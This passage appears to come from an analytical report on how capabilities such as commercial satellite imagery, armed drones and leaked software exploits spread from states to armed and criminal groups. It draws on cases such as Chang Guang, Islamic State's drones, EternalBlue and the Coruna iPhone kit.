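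In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang of directly supporting Houthi attacks. Al Arabiya's *US says China satellite company aiding attacks by Yemen's Houthis* (2025) reports that the department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, at first gave no details and later referred to "a Chinese company providing satellite imagery to the Houthis". American officials had told the Financial Times that the Houthis used the images to target warships and merchant vessels. Chang Guang called the charge "completely fabricated and maliciously slanderous" in a statement quoted in Space and Defense's *Chang Guang Satellite Technology Denies Supporting Houthi Rebels*.

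The State Department repeated the accusation in May 2026, when it sanctioned Chang Guang for collecting pictures of American and allied bases at Iran's request. It added no evidence for the earlier accusation, and China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* called the sanctions vague. The American government may well have intelligence that it can't publish. But it hasn't published any picture, order or record of payment, so the case for this sale is much weaker than the case for the sale to Wagner.

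In July 2026 the Houthis hit three Saudi-flagged tankers in four days. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis May be Using Real-Time Satellite Intelligence for Targeting* took such selective targeting as a sign that they now had nearly live satellite pictures, probably with Iran's help. That is a reasonable guess, but public ship tracking is a simpler explanation. Merchant ships normally broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone with a cheap receiver or a subscription to a tracking website can look for Saudi ones. If the Houthis do receive fresh pictures through Iran, they are getting them from a state rather than buying them.

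### A service and a copy

A satellite company keeps much more control over its product than Zimmermann had over PGP. Once PGP was online, he had no control over who used it, and every copy worked as well as the original. A satellite company's customer gets one picture and has to order again for the next. The company can then refuse the order, delay it, blur the picture or supply an older one.

The Daily Telegraph reported that after the Basra raids Google replaced its pictures of British positions with ones from before the war. Google confirmed only that it was talking to the military, and Ogle Earth's *Did Google censor Basra imagery?* (2007) questioned whether the swap had happened. European authorities later cut off the public's access to pictures of the Red Sea, according to Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea*. AI developers can keep the control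 over access that satellite companies have by running a model on their own computers and selling access to it, but they give up that control, as Zimmermann did, if they let people download the model.

Refusing to supply satellite pictures doesn't remove the copies customers already have, and a printout of a base stays useful as long as the buildings stay where they are. In August 2006 Bahrain's government ordered internet providers to block Google Earth, possibly to hide the estates of the country's rich. The Open Source Center reported that activists responded by passing round a file of annotated screenshots. The ban lasted three days. Withholding pictures for a few days is much more effective at hiding a moving ship or army, because old pictures of them quickly go out of date.

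The seller also has to know whom to refuse. On paper, Wagner's order came from a food company, and it went to a reseller rather than the satellites' maker. One seller's refusal also achieves little if another will take the order. When reporters asked Google about the rockets from Gaza, it replied that its pictures were available from numerous other sources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Guardian': Terrorists use Google Earth in attacks*. When IKONOS was the only private satellite offering 1-metre pictures, pressure on one American company could have closed most of the market. By 2022 a buyer could go to China even if every Western company refused.

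Sanctions can make business harder for such a seller, but they don't give Washington control of the seller's satellites. The State Department announced its sanctions against Chang Guang on 8 May 2026. On 1 June the company posted detailed pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California, and a spokesman called this "routine satellite news" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*).

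## Armed drones: first uses and surveys of armed groups

A drone supplier loses most of its control over drones once it delivers them, whereas a satellite company can still refuse a customer's next order. Iran gave military drones to armed groups it supports, and other groups bought consumer drones and fitted them with explosives. The two types appeared at different times, so the lag between state and non-state use depends on which type counts as an armed drone.

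### The Predator

The Predator was an American surveillance aircraft that could circle for about a day while its crew watched the video from a ground station. In February 2001 the US Air Force test-fired Hellfire missiles from a Predator, and that October armed Predators carried out their first strikes, in Afghanistan. October 2001 is the most sensible starting date for this capability because a single aircraft could now find a person, follow him for hours and kill him.

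Other starting dates are possible. Hariri and Wingender start in 1995, with the unarmed Predator, while Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* traces American use of armed drones back to the Vietnam War. Drones that attack by crashing into their targets have a separate history, and Israel was exporting one, the Harpy, in the 1990s. Most of the attack drones Iran has given to armed groups are of this kind, so counting from 2001 makes the groups' lag behind states look several years shorter than it was.

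### Drones from Iran

Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, was a target of drones before it used them. According to *On the Horizon*, a study of drone terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Israel used a drone in 1992 to guide the air strike that killed the group's leader. By 1997 Hezbollah had reportedly learned to intercept unprotected video from Israeli drones. It used the video to ambush a naval commando unit, killing 12 soldiers. Hezbollah was first seen flying its own drone seven years later.

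In November 2004, a Hezbollah drone crossed into northern Israel and returned. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, cite reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had supplied both the aircraft and the training. Hezbollah launched at least three more drones during the 2006 war, and Israel shot them all down. *On the Horizon* reports that one carried about 30 kilograms of explosives. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, describes three armed drones allegedly carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each. Hezbollah's leader had boasted of that higher figure before the war, so the 30-kilogram figure is probably safer.

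The 2006 flights show that an armed group had an armed drone for the first time, but not that it used the drone effectively. In Haugstvedt's records, the next drone attack by any armed group came eight years later, when Hezbollah bombed the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria.

The Houthis' early Qasef drones in Yemen were nearly identical to an Iranian model and could fly about 145 kilometres. In January 2019 the Houthis exploded a drone above the stage at a military parade and killed Yemen's head of military intelligence. The Americans armed the Predator for this kind of targeted killing, although a parade is much easier to find than a man in hiding. By February 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the range of the longest-range Houthi drone at 2,500 kilometres. *On the Horizon* attributes this progress mainly to Iranian designs, technical help and training, though the Houthis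 also buy parts on the world market.

Iran has supplied drones to other groups too, and CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients. Militants in Iraq and Syria attempted or carried out nearly a dozen drone attacks on American targets in the first seven months of 2021, mostly with midsize fixed-wing craft (Doctor and Walsh, *The Militant Drone Playbook*, 2021). None of these attacks killed anyone. In January 2024 a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three soldiers and injured more than 40, and an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq claimed responsibility.

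### Drones from a shop

Groups without a state sponsor tried for twenty years to use drones and mostly failed, even when they had money and trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had physicists and chemists among its members and a fortune estimated at more than $1.5 billion at its peak. In 1994 it tried to spray nerve gas from a remote-controlled helicopter, which crashed. In 2002 American supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group later responsible for the Mumbai attack, bought control equipment with an advertised range of five miles, then complained to the seller that it lost reception after 200 metres.

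Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate whom the FBI arrested in 2011, planned to crash model aircraft filled with explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. He thought he could get planes that carried 20 kilograms, but the ones he obtained could carry about 2.5. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues conclude that range, control, payload and cost still limited armed groups' use of drones when the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom in January 2013. It was a small quadcopter that a beginner could fly straight out of the box, and it was far cheaper than earlier drones of similar quality.

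Islamic State was using drones to film and scout by 2014. Its first lethal drone attack, in October 2016, worked as a booby trap. Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq brought down a small drone, and an explosive disguised as a battery went off on the ground, killing two of them and wounding two French soldiers.

The Islamic State began bombing from the air within months. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018) describes a propaganda video from January 2017 in which modified quadcopters drop small munitions on their targets nearly a dozen times, with fair accuracy. By that spring the group was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled a day in the battle for Mosul when about 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. In September 2017 there were only seven reported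 sightings of the group's drones.

### Mexico, Myanmar, the Sahel and Colombia

Other groups copied the method. In July 2018, a drone carrying a threatening message and two disabled grenades landed outside the home of the public safety secretary of Baja California, Mexico. Haugstvedt could verify 22 attacks in Mexico by the end of 2023, most of them involving drug cartels. Mexican officials counted many more but gave no details.

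In Myanmar he found 27, mainly by the People's Defence Force, which is fighting the army that seized power in 2021. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the quick adoption of drones there to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, improvised workshops and loose networks in which groups share what they learn.

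*African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how African groups used drones mainly for surveillance before they turned to attacks. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. JNIM (al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel) and a separatist group in Mali carried out more than half of them. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that JNIM alone was involved in more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the counts probably use different definitions.

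Even for a single attack, it can be unclear whether a group used armed drones. After Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026, some reports described drones carrying explosives and others only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*).

Colombia has had the steepest rise. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED, which records violent events worldwide, counted one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia's defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333. The ministry's total is more than twice ACLED's, but on either count armed groups went from almost no attacks to several a week in two years.

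### First-person-view drones and help from Ukraine

The pilot of a *first-person-view drone* sees through its camera, usually with goggles, and steers it into the target at high speed. Russia and Ukraine made it a standard weapon, and by March 2024 Ukraine was acquiring at least 50,000 a month. That autumn Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that soon overthrew the Syrian government, used these drones against tanks, artillery and command posts. Rebels in Mali have since used them too. First-person-view drones reached armed groups within about two years of their large-scale use in Ukraine, far faster than the first armed drones spread to such groups.

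*On the Horizon* cites reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent HTS about 150 first-person-view drones and around 20 experienced operators for use against an ally of Russia. If the reports are true, a state again determined when an armed group gained the capability, this time by providing people as well as equipment. But HTS also had its own drone workshops, with 3D printers, so it may not have needed the help to get started.

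A similar claim about Hamas has less support. On 7 October 2023, the group used small commercial drones to knock out cameras and observation towers along the Gaza border before its fighters crossed. The head of Ukraine's military intelligence suggested that Hamas had learned from Russia, which is possible, but he had an obvious interest in blaming Russia. Hamas could also have learned by watching videos of the war in Ukraine.

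Armed groups also teach one another. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are helping al-Shabaab and Islamic State's branch in Somalia develop their drones, though so far mostly for purposes other than attack.

### Is a quadcopter with a grenade an armed drone?

In *Off the Shelf*, Chávez and Swed (2020) found only three armed groups with military-grade drones: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. When they included commercial models, they found 40 groups, on every continent except Antarctica. They argue that earlier researchers underestimated the threat by ignoring consumer drones or lumping them together with military ones.

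The case against counting quadcopters is that they can do much less than a Predator. A Predator's crew could watch a house all day from another continent and then fire a guided missile. An early Phantom quadcopter could fly for less than half an hour, had to stay within a few kilometres of its pilot, and could carry less than a kilogram. Rassler, who takes the threat seriously, also notes that Islamic State's drones did not kill large numbers of people.

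The argument for including armed drones here comes from soldiers who faced them. In Mosul, operators used drones to drop bombs, correct mortar fire and guide suicide drivers through the streets by radio. Before 2014, hardly any group without state backing could have done this from the air. American jets controlled the sky above the city but could do very little against a machine that one infantry officer described as "barely a cubic foot in volume".

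The two sides are right about different tasks. A quadcopter is a good functional substitute over a battlefield a few kilometres wide, but not for a long search followed by a strike at great distance. The Houthis' long-range drones can reach a distant target, but their operators usually have to know where it is before launch.

There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a Predator-class aircraft for that whole job. Such aircraft are expensive and need trained crews, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, discourages their sale. Captured ones have been of little use so far. Chávez and Swed count 18 military drones that Islamic State seized in 2016, including an American Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, but the group mostly boasted about them. They also mention reports that an insurgent group flew a Shahed-129, an Iranian aircraft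 similar to the Predator, against American forces in 2017. The American military said at the time that the aircraft belonged to forces fighting for the Syrian government, so this incident is a poor candidate for the first case.

The table gives the lag under each answer, to the nearest year.

| What counts | Milestone | Date | Years since October 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any armed drone, even from a state | Hezbollah launches explosive-laden drones at Israel | 2006 | 5 |
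| A consumer drone that kills | Islamic State's booby-trapped drone | October 2016 | 15 |
| A consumer drone that drops bombs | Islamic State's bombing video | January 2017 | 15 |
| Killing a chosen commander with a military drone | Houthi attack on the parade | January 2019 | 17 |
| A Predator-class aircraft doing the whole job | No documented case | – | At least 25 |

For the first eleven years of the fifteen-year lag for consumer drones, nobody could buy a cheap drone that a beginner could fly reliably. Islamic State killed with a small drone less than four years after the Phantom went on sale. A forecaster in 2001 trying to predict when armed drones would spread would therefore have done better to study the toy and camera industries than the armed groups.

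### Which groups adopt drones

Chávez and Swed also looked for what drone users have in common, comparing 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*. The strongest predictor of adoption was a group's ties to other armed groups. Groups that attacked more intensively and drug-trafficking groups were also more likely to have drones. Iranian sponsorship made adoption more likely too, in line with the existing literature, which had suggested that the typical user was a jihadist group in the Middle East with territory and Iranian backing.

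These correlations don't establish that groups learn about drones from their allies, because capable groups may attract more allies. Swed (2019) explains in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* that the data come from open sources. Journalists pay more attention to groups that attack often, so a group that rarely attacks could easily have a drone that goes unrecorded.

Ties may matter less as drones become easier to use. Knoll's *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns* (2016) compared the spread of suicide bombing between 1981 and 2000 with that of seven kinds of home-made bomb during the Iraq War. Suicide bombing passed between groups in the same social network in 11 of 12 instances. In Iraq, the more complex bombs also stayed within networks, but the simpler ones spread to groups with no such connection. Building a quadcopter that dropped bombs reliably still took some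 experimenting in 2016, but later groups could copy a proven design. Myanmar and Colombia would be good places to test this because drone attacks became common there only after Chávez and Swed's data end.

A second kind of study counts attacks instead of groups. Haugstvedt and Jacobsen's *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (2020) drew on 440 incidents, and Haugstvedt's update covers 1,122 from 2006 to the end of 2023. He found them through news alerts, conflict maps, social media and an existing terrorism database. The Houthis carried out 431 and Islamic State 257. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 percent of the total, so the few groups supplied by states account for much of the recorded attacks.

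Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, surveyed how such groups used drones on the battlefield and for wider strategic purposes, and asked whether the threat deserved the attention it was getting. Haugstvedt's counts help with that question. In the 623 attacks for which he had a death toll, 494 people died, an average of 0.79 per attack. Two attacks on military sites in Yemen and Syria, which also involved missiles, account for at least 200 of those deaths. Without them, the average falls to just under 0.5.

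About half the attacks were on military targets, and half of all attacks reached their target. Defenders intercepted 37 percent, up from 21 percent in the 2020 study. If the update kept the first 440 attacks and added 682, defenders stopped nearly half of the new ones. So most drone attacks up to 2023 were small, and armies were getting better at stopping them. But a weapon that halts an advance or closes an airport can matter without killing many people.

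Haugstvedt's total is certainly too low. It includes only 257 attacks by Islamic State across all years, but Rassler estimates that the group carried out at least 60 a month in the spring of 2017, a rate that would pass 257 in five months. News outlets rarely report small attacks during a battle individually but nearly always report attacks on airports and tankers, so the dataset probably exaggerates the Houthis' share.

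The geography of drone attacks has also changed since 2023. Haugstvedt found that 91.3 percent were in the Middle East and North Africa, and two years later *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) still put the share above 90 percent. But the other 8.7 percent of Haugstvedt's total is only about 98 attacks in 18 years, while ACLED recorded 149 in Colombia alone in 2025.

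ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) has by far the largest count, listing 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. They operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. Some of the rise from Chávez and Swed's 40 groups must come from ACLED's counting method, which includes gangs and militias and probably lists many small local forces in Myanmar separately. Even so, 58 new users in one year is more than Chávez and Swed had found in total by 2020. Non-state groups' use of consumer drones has clearly become routine, roughly two decades after the first Predator strikes.

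### An adoption curve with four stages

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe armed groups' adoption of consumer technology as a four-stage curve. They base the curve on two cases, drones and Islamic State's use of social media.

1. In *early adoption*, a group tries a product that is not yet good enough and usually fails.
2. In *iteration*, the manufacturer improves the product for its ordinary customers. The group keeps experimenting and gets the benefit of those improvements without paying for the research.
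3. At *breakthrough*, the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. In *competition*, governments and companies develop countermeasures, the group looks for ways round them, and the outcome is open.

They date the first three stages for drones to 1994–2005, 2005–2014 and 2014–2018. They say the curve is a common pattern, not a law, since some groups never succeed and others do well at the first attempt.

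Islamic State's purchases fit the idea of iteration well. In 2014 one of its supply networks mainly bought components for home-built drones, but in 2015, when better consumer models were on the market, it switched to buying complete drones. The group's early armed drones either failed to explode or exploded long after soldiers had captured them. It used forms to record the mission type and location of its flights, and could learn from these records.

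The first stage fits less well. The failures between 1994 and 2005 were by Aum Shinrikyo and other groups, and there is little sign that Islamic State learned from those failures. It went from its first surveillance flights to a bombing campaign in about three years. The curve therefore describes the state of the market better than the progress of any one group. A group that starts late can skip most of the curve, and a group with a sponsor can skip part of it, as Hezbollah did.

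The fourth stage is hard to judge from this case. In 2017 DJI changed its software to stop its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria, but within months hackers were selling a way round the block for $200. Islamic State's drone activity collapsed that year, but the group also lost Mosul in July and most of Raqqa by September. The loss of its workshops and launch sites probably contributed more to the collapse than any countermeasure. Sangwan (2026), in *Modern Warfare*, reports that Islamic State supporters then moved technical teaching online, where they steadily produced guides and short tutorials.

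A bigger weakness is that both cases behind the curve are successes, so it can't show how often groups give up during iteration. It also doesn't predict how long a stage will last. *On the Horizon* instead proposes long plateaus with short bursts of change, and places a plateau between 2018 and 2024. This plateau is in methods, which is consistent with ACLED's rapidly growing count of users, because hundreds of groups were copying methods that Islamic State had worked out by 2017.

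### A model of technology transfer

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland that studies terrorism, modelled how suppliers transfer technology to terrorists. *Modelling Terrorist Technology Transfer* (Earnhardt and Ackerman, 2019) presents the first version of the model. According to the full chapter, published in a collection from the consultancy NSI (2019), a transfer involves a supplier, a terrorist recipient and sometimes one or more intermediaries. It has four stages: motivation, finding a partner and bargaining, the transfer itself, and the outcome. The model has ten parts, which cover what each of the three parties does in each of the first three stages and what the recipient ends up with.

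The model's purpose is to find points where a transfer can fail. A group may find no supplier, the two sides may not agree, the supplier may back out, or the authorities may intercept the goods. The model also suggests that transfers succeed more often when the recipient holds territory and when it combines legal and illegal channels.

Islamic State had both advantages. Its territory gave it room for workshops and test flights. Rassler traced its purchases of drones and related components to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers used ordinary-looking businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain to buy equipment legally and pass it on to the group. However, this case only weakly supports the model, because the researchers may have had Islamic State in mind when they built the model. According to START's *Motivations, Mechanisms and Determinants of Terrorist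 Technology Transfer*, drones were one of the project's two pilot case studies.

The model's possible failure points are a more useful test, and this case shows a gap in them. One stage of the model covers finding a partner and bargaining, but a shop that sells quadcopters to the public will sell to almost anyone and does not know that it is supplying a terrorist group. Killing an intermediary also achieved little. An American air strike killed one of the brothers in December 2015, but the group carried out its first lethal drone attack ten months later, and its bombing campaign peaked more than a year after the strike. Nine of the group's quadcopters that investigators later recovered and traced had come through other firms.

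The model fits Hezbollah and the Houthis better. Both depended heavily on one supplier, which knew who they were and could have refused to supply them.

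## Software exploits: leaks, resale and how long secret flaws last

Hezbollah depended on Iran for its drones, but a group may need only one copied file to obtain a software exploit, and the owner may not notice the copying for years. Unlike drones, though, exploits go out of date. Once a software maker learns of the flaw an exploit uses, it can issue a correction, called a patch, and the exploit stops working on devices that install it. A flaw the maker doesn't yet know about is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it, and the term also covers exploits for such flaws.

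Criminals have long written exploits too, so governments never had hacking to themselves. Governments' main advantage was in breaking into up-to-date devices. Attackers need zero-days (flaws with no patch yet) for those targets, as Ablon and Bogart explained in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), but they can get into neglected devices through flaws that already have patches. If criminals first used a state's exploit after the patch came out, the date is therefore a much weaker measure of how fast they caught up with governments.

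### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit against the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The agency used it for more than five years, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. During that time some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. If that period ended with the patch, the first use was in early 2012 at the latest. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, says only that the American government discovered the flaw before 2014.

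In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools that it said came from the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking team that security researchers link to the NSA. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and many other tools.

The first large wave of attacks came a week later, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017). Within four weeks of the leak, DoublePulsar, a leaked program that gives attackers continued access to a computer, was on more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries. On 12 May WannaCry began to spread, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*.

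In December 2017 the American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which had looked like the work of criminals. If that is right, WannaCry was one state using another's weapon, and the best candidate for the first criminal use is a network of hijacked computers that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. The security company Proofpoint found that this network had used the exploit as early as April 2017 and may have been larger than WannaCry, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. The mining suggests that ordinary criminals ran the network but doesn't prove it, since North Korea's hackers also work for money.

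Apparent criminal use of EternalBlue therefore came at least five years after the NSA first used it, but at most sixteen days after the leak. For nearly all of that time, criminals had no access to the exploit, so their skill made little difference to when they first used it. By the time they got it, the patch was a month old, and the exploit worked only on the hundreds of thousands of computers that nobody had updated. Criminals had therefore acquired a functional substitute for what the NSA once had.

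### Buckeye had related tools a year earlier

Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, used a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar tool more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group used it against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and an hour later against an educational institution in Belgium.

Buckeye, which did not have EternalBlue, installed DoublePulsar with an exploit tool that used two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. Two of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers later published relied on one of these flaws. The other flaw was Buckeye's own, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019, after Symantec had found and reported it. Buckeye's first known use of it was almost three years earlier.

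Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the tools. It thinks the group may have rebuilt them from recorded network traffic, perhaps captured while the Equation Group was attacking a computer that Buckeye was watching. It considers it less likely that the tools came from a badly secured Equation Group server or an insider. Buckeye never used the control program in the leaked collection, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also seemed to be newer than the leaked one, so it probably didn't come from the same collection.

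If the traffic theory is right, an agency risks giving away an exploit every time it uses one. Satellite photography doesn't carry this risk, because the people being photographed don't receive the technology.

The date Buckeye began using the tools is a poor guide to when non-state groups got them, because many researchers believe Buckeye works for the Chinese government. The tools may have spread further, though. Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, but someone kept using its exploit tool and its version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018.

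### Coruna

Nobody published Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, yet it reached three very different users within a year. It contains 23 exploits arranged in five chains. An attacker needs a chain because an iPhone has several layers of protection, and each exploit gets through one of them. The victim only has to open a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows the kit through 2025:

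- In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users from one area.
- By the end of the year, a group in China that was after money had put the whole kit on a large number of fake websites, most of them about finance. It attacked iPhones that visited them anywhere in the world and looked for cryptocurrency wallets.

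The criminals apparently did not write the exploits. The comments in the exploit code are in native English, while the modules that stole from wallets logged their activity in Chinese. The group also put a test version online with all the internal code names readable, which is how Google learned the kit's name. Despite this mistake, the group could operate one of the most elaborate iPhone kits anyone has found.

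The kit works on iPhone software versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. On 22 January 2024 Apple patched the browser flaw used to get into the newest of those versions. Google first saw the kit a year later, so everyone attacked with it in these three campaigns had old software. Someone had probably used it earlier, when it still worked on updated phones, but we don't know who or for how long.

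| | NSA tools | Coruna |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known use | 2012 or before (EternalBlue) | February 2025 |
| Use by another country's suspected spies | 31 March 2016 (Buckeye, related tools) | Summer 2025 |
| Patch for the main flaw | March 2017 | January 2024 |
| Publication | 14 April 2017 | None known |
| Apparent criminal use | April 2017 | End of 2025 |

Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how the kit spread but suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Such a market would make sense because an ageing exploit can still be useful to thieves. It is of little use to a spy agency whose target updates his phone, but a thief who attacks every visitor to a website needs only some of them to be behind on their updates. Fifteen days after reporting on Coruna, Google published a report on DarkSword, another chain of iPhone exploits that several groups had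 adopted.

The evidence that Coruna began as an American government tool is good but indirect. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify, who thought it "very likely" because the code resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the American government. Two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, told TechCrunch that the contractor's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reproduces that report, which also describes the surveillance company's customer as a government.

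If the developers wrote Coruna's oldest exploits when the targeted software was new, in 2019 or 2020, Coruna took five or six years to reach criminals, about as long as EternalBlue did. But they may have added support for old phones later, which would make the lag shorter.

### What Peter Williams sold

The court case closest to Coruna is that of Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He admitted that over three years he took eight exploit components, which the company meant to sell only to the American government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, puts the company's loss at $35 million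 and says the broker advertises to customers including the Russian government.

Zetter describes the theft in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams, the executive, copied files to a portable drive, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them on. He first approached the buyer in April 2022 and signed his last contract in June 2025, using a false name each time. Trenchant learned only in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components. It then put Williams in charge of the person investigating the leak.

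The US Treasury says that the buyer was a firm called Operation Zero and that the firm resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, but he kept selling. One of the people the Treasury sanctioned for helping Operation Zero's owner is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. This connection doesn't show that the gang received any of the tools.

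The suggested link between Williams and Coruna is circumstantial. Trenchant reportedly helped to make the kit, Trenchant manager Williams sold tools to a Russian broker, and suspected Russian spies later used the kit. The court's findings don't connect Williams with Coruna, the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention it, and the public court records don't describe what the stolen components did.

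Williams may well have been the source of some of Coruna. The dates fit, but this is still a guess. Google first saw the kit with a surveillance company's customer, and there is no public evidence that this company bought from Operation Zero. A second, fairly weak objection is that Coruna has 23 exploits and Williams admitted to only eight components. If each component was one exploit, at least 15 must have got out some other way, but a component could be a whole chain of exploits.

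Even without Coruna, the case shows that trade secrets can leak from a contractor for two and a half years before the company finds out. The broker paid extra if an exploit kept working after the sale, which suggests that at least some of the tools were live zero-days. If so, the sale transferred the full capability, whereas the criminals used exploits that had already been patched.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

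A government can also lose a zero-day when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart studied how often this happens using records from a company that develops exploits, which they call BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. By March 2016, outsiders had found and published about 36 percent of the underlying flaws, and BUSBY had published another 4 percent itself. Routine rewriting of the software had removed 10 percent, apparently without anyone noticing a security problem.

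Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. A flaw that is still secret counts as a survivor for as long as the records follow it, then drops out of the calculation. They applied this method to 127 exploits with known start dates that were either still secret or had become public because of outsiders.

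Half of these flaws became public within 5.07 years. A quarter stayed secret for less than about 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. EternalBlue's five or more years of secrecy were therefore not unusual.

The mean of 6.9 years rests on a further assumption, because the longest-lived flaws were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart assumed that a flaw runs the same risk of discovery in every year of its life, which fitted the data reasonably well. The chance that it is still secret after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/6.9). The margin of error for the mean runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

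They also looked for features that would predict a long or short life, such as the type of flaw or the software it was in, and found none that was statistically significant. With so few exploits to study, they could easily have missed a feature that mattered.

An average of 6.9 years is probably too long for an exploit's working life, because it leaves out flaws that disappeared when the software maker rewrote the code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working for this reason. But BUSBY held back 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Most of these were presumably still secret, and including them would have raised the average.

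Logan Brown, who runs a company that sells zero-days, gave a much shorter estimate in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In his experience, the average was nearer one year and the longest was three. BUSBY's purchases partly support him. It bought nine exploits from outsiders, and the seven whose flaws became public had lasted 1.4 years on average. More people may know about a flaw that is for sale, or the seller may be getting rid of it because he expects it to become public soon. Either way, 6.9 years looks more like the life of an exploit that a skilled team finds and keeps to itself.

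### Why 6.9 years and 5.7 percent don't match

The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders find and publish 5.76 percent of the flaws in a stockpile in a year. That is less than half the rate implied by a mean life of 6.9 years. If the risk is constant, a flaw with that mean life has a 13.5 percent chance of becoming public in any one year. A yearly risk of 5.76 percent would mean an average life of almost 17 years.

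The 6.9-year figure comes from tracking individual flaws from the day BUSBY found them. The 5.76 percent figure comes from checking the whole stockpile once a year, counting the flaws that had become public and removing them before the next check. The stockpile also included flaws that belonged to neither of the survival study's two groups, because a code rewrite had removed them or their status was uncertain. These flaws made the stockpile larger without adding to the number that outsiders had found.

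The 5.76 percent is also a median, the middle value when the years are put in order. Discoveries came in bursts, so a few years could have had much higher rates without changing the median. Over 90 days the median was 0.87 percent, and over 30 days it was zero, because in most months nobody found anything. Treating that zero as the monthly risk would imply that the flaws would stay secret forever, but about 40 percent of them became public over the full 14 years.

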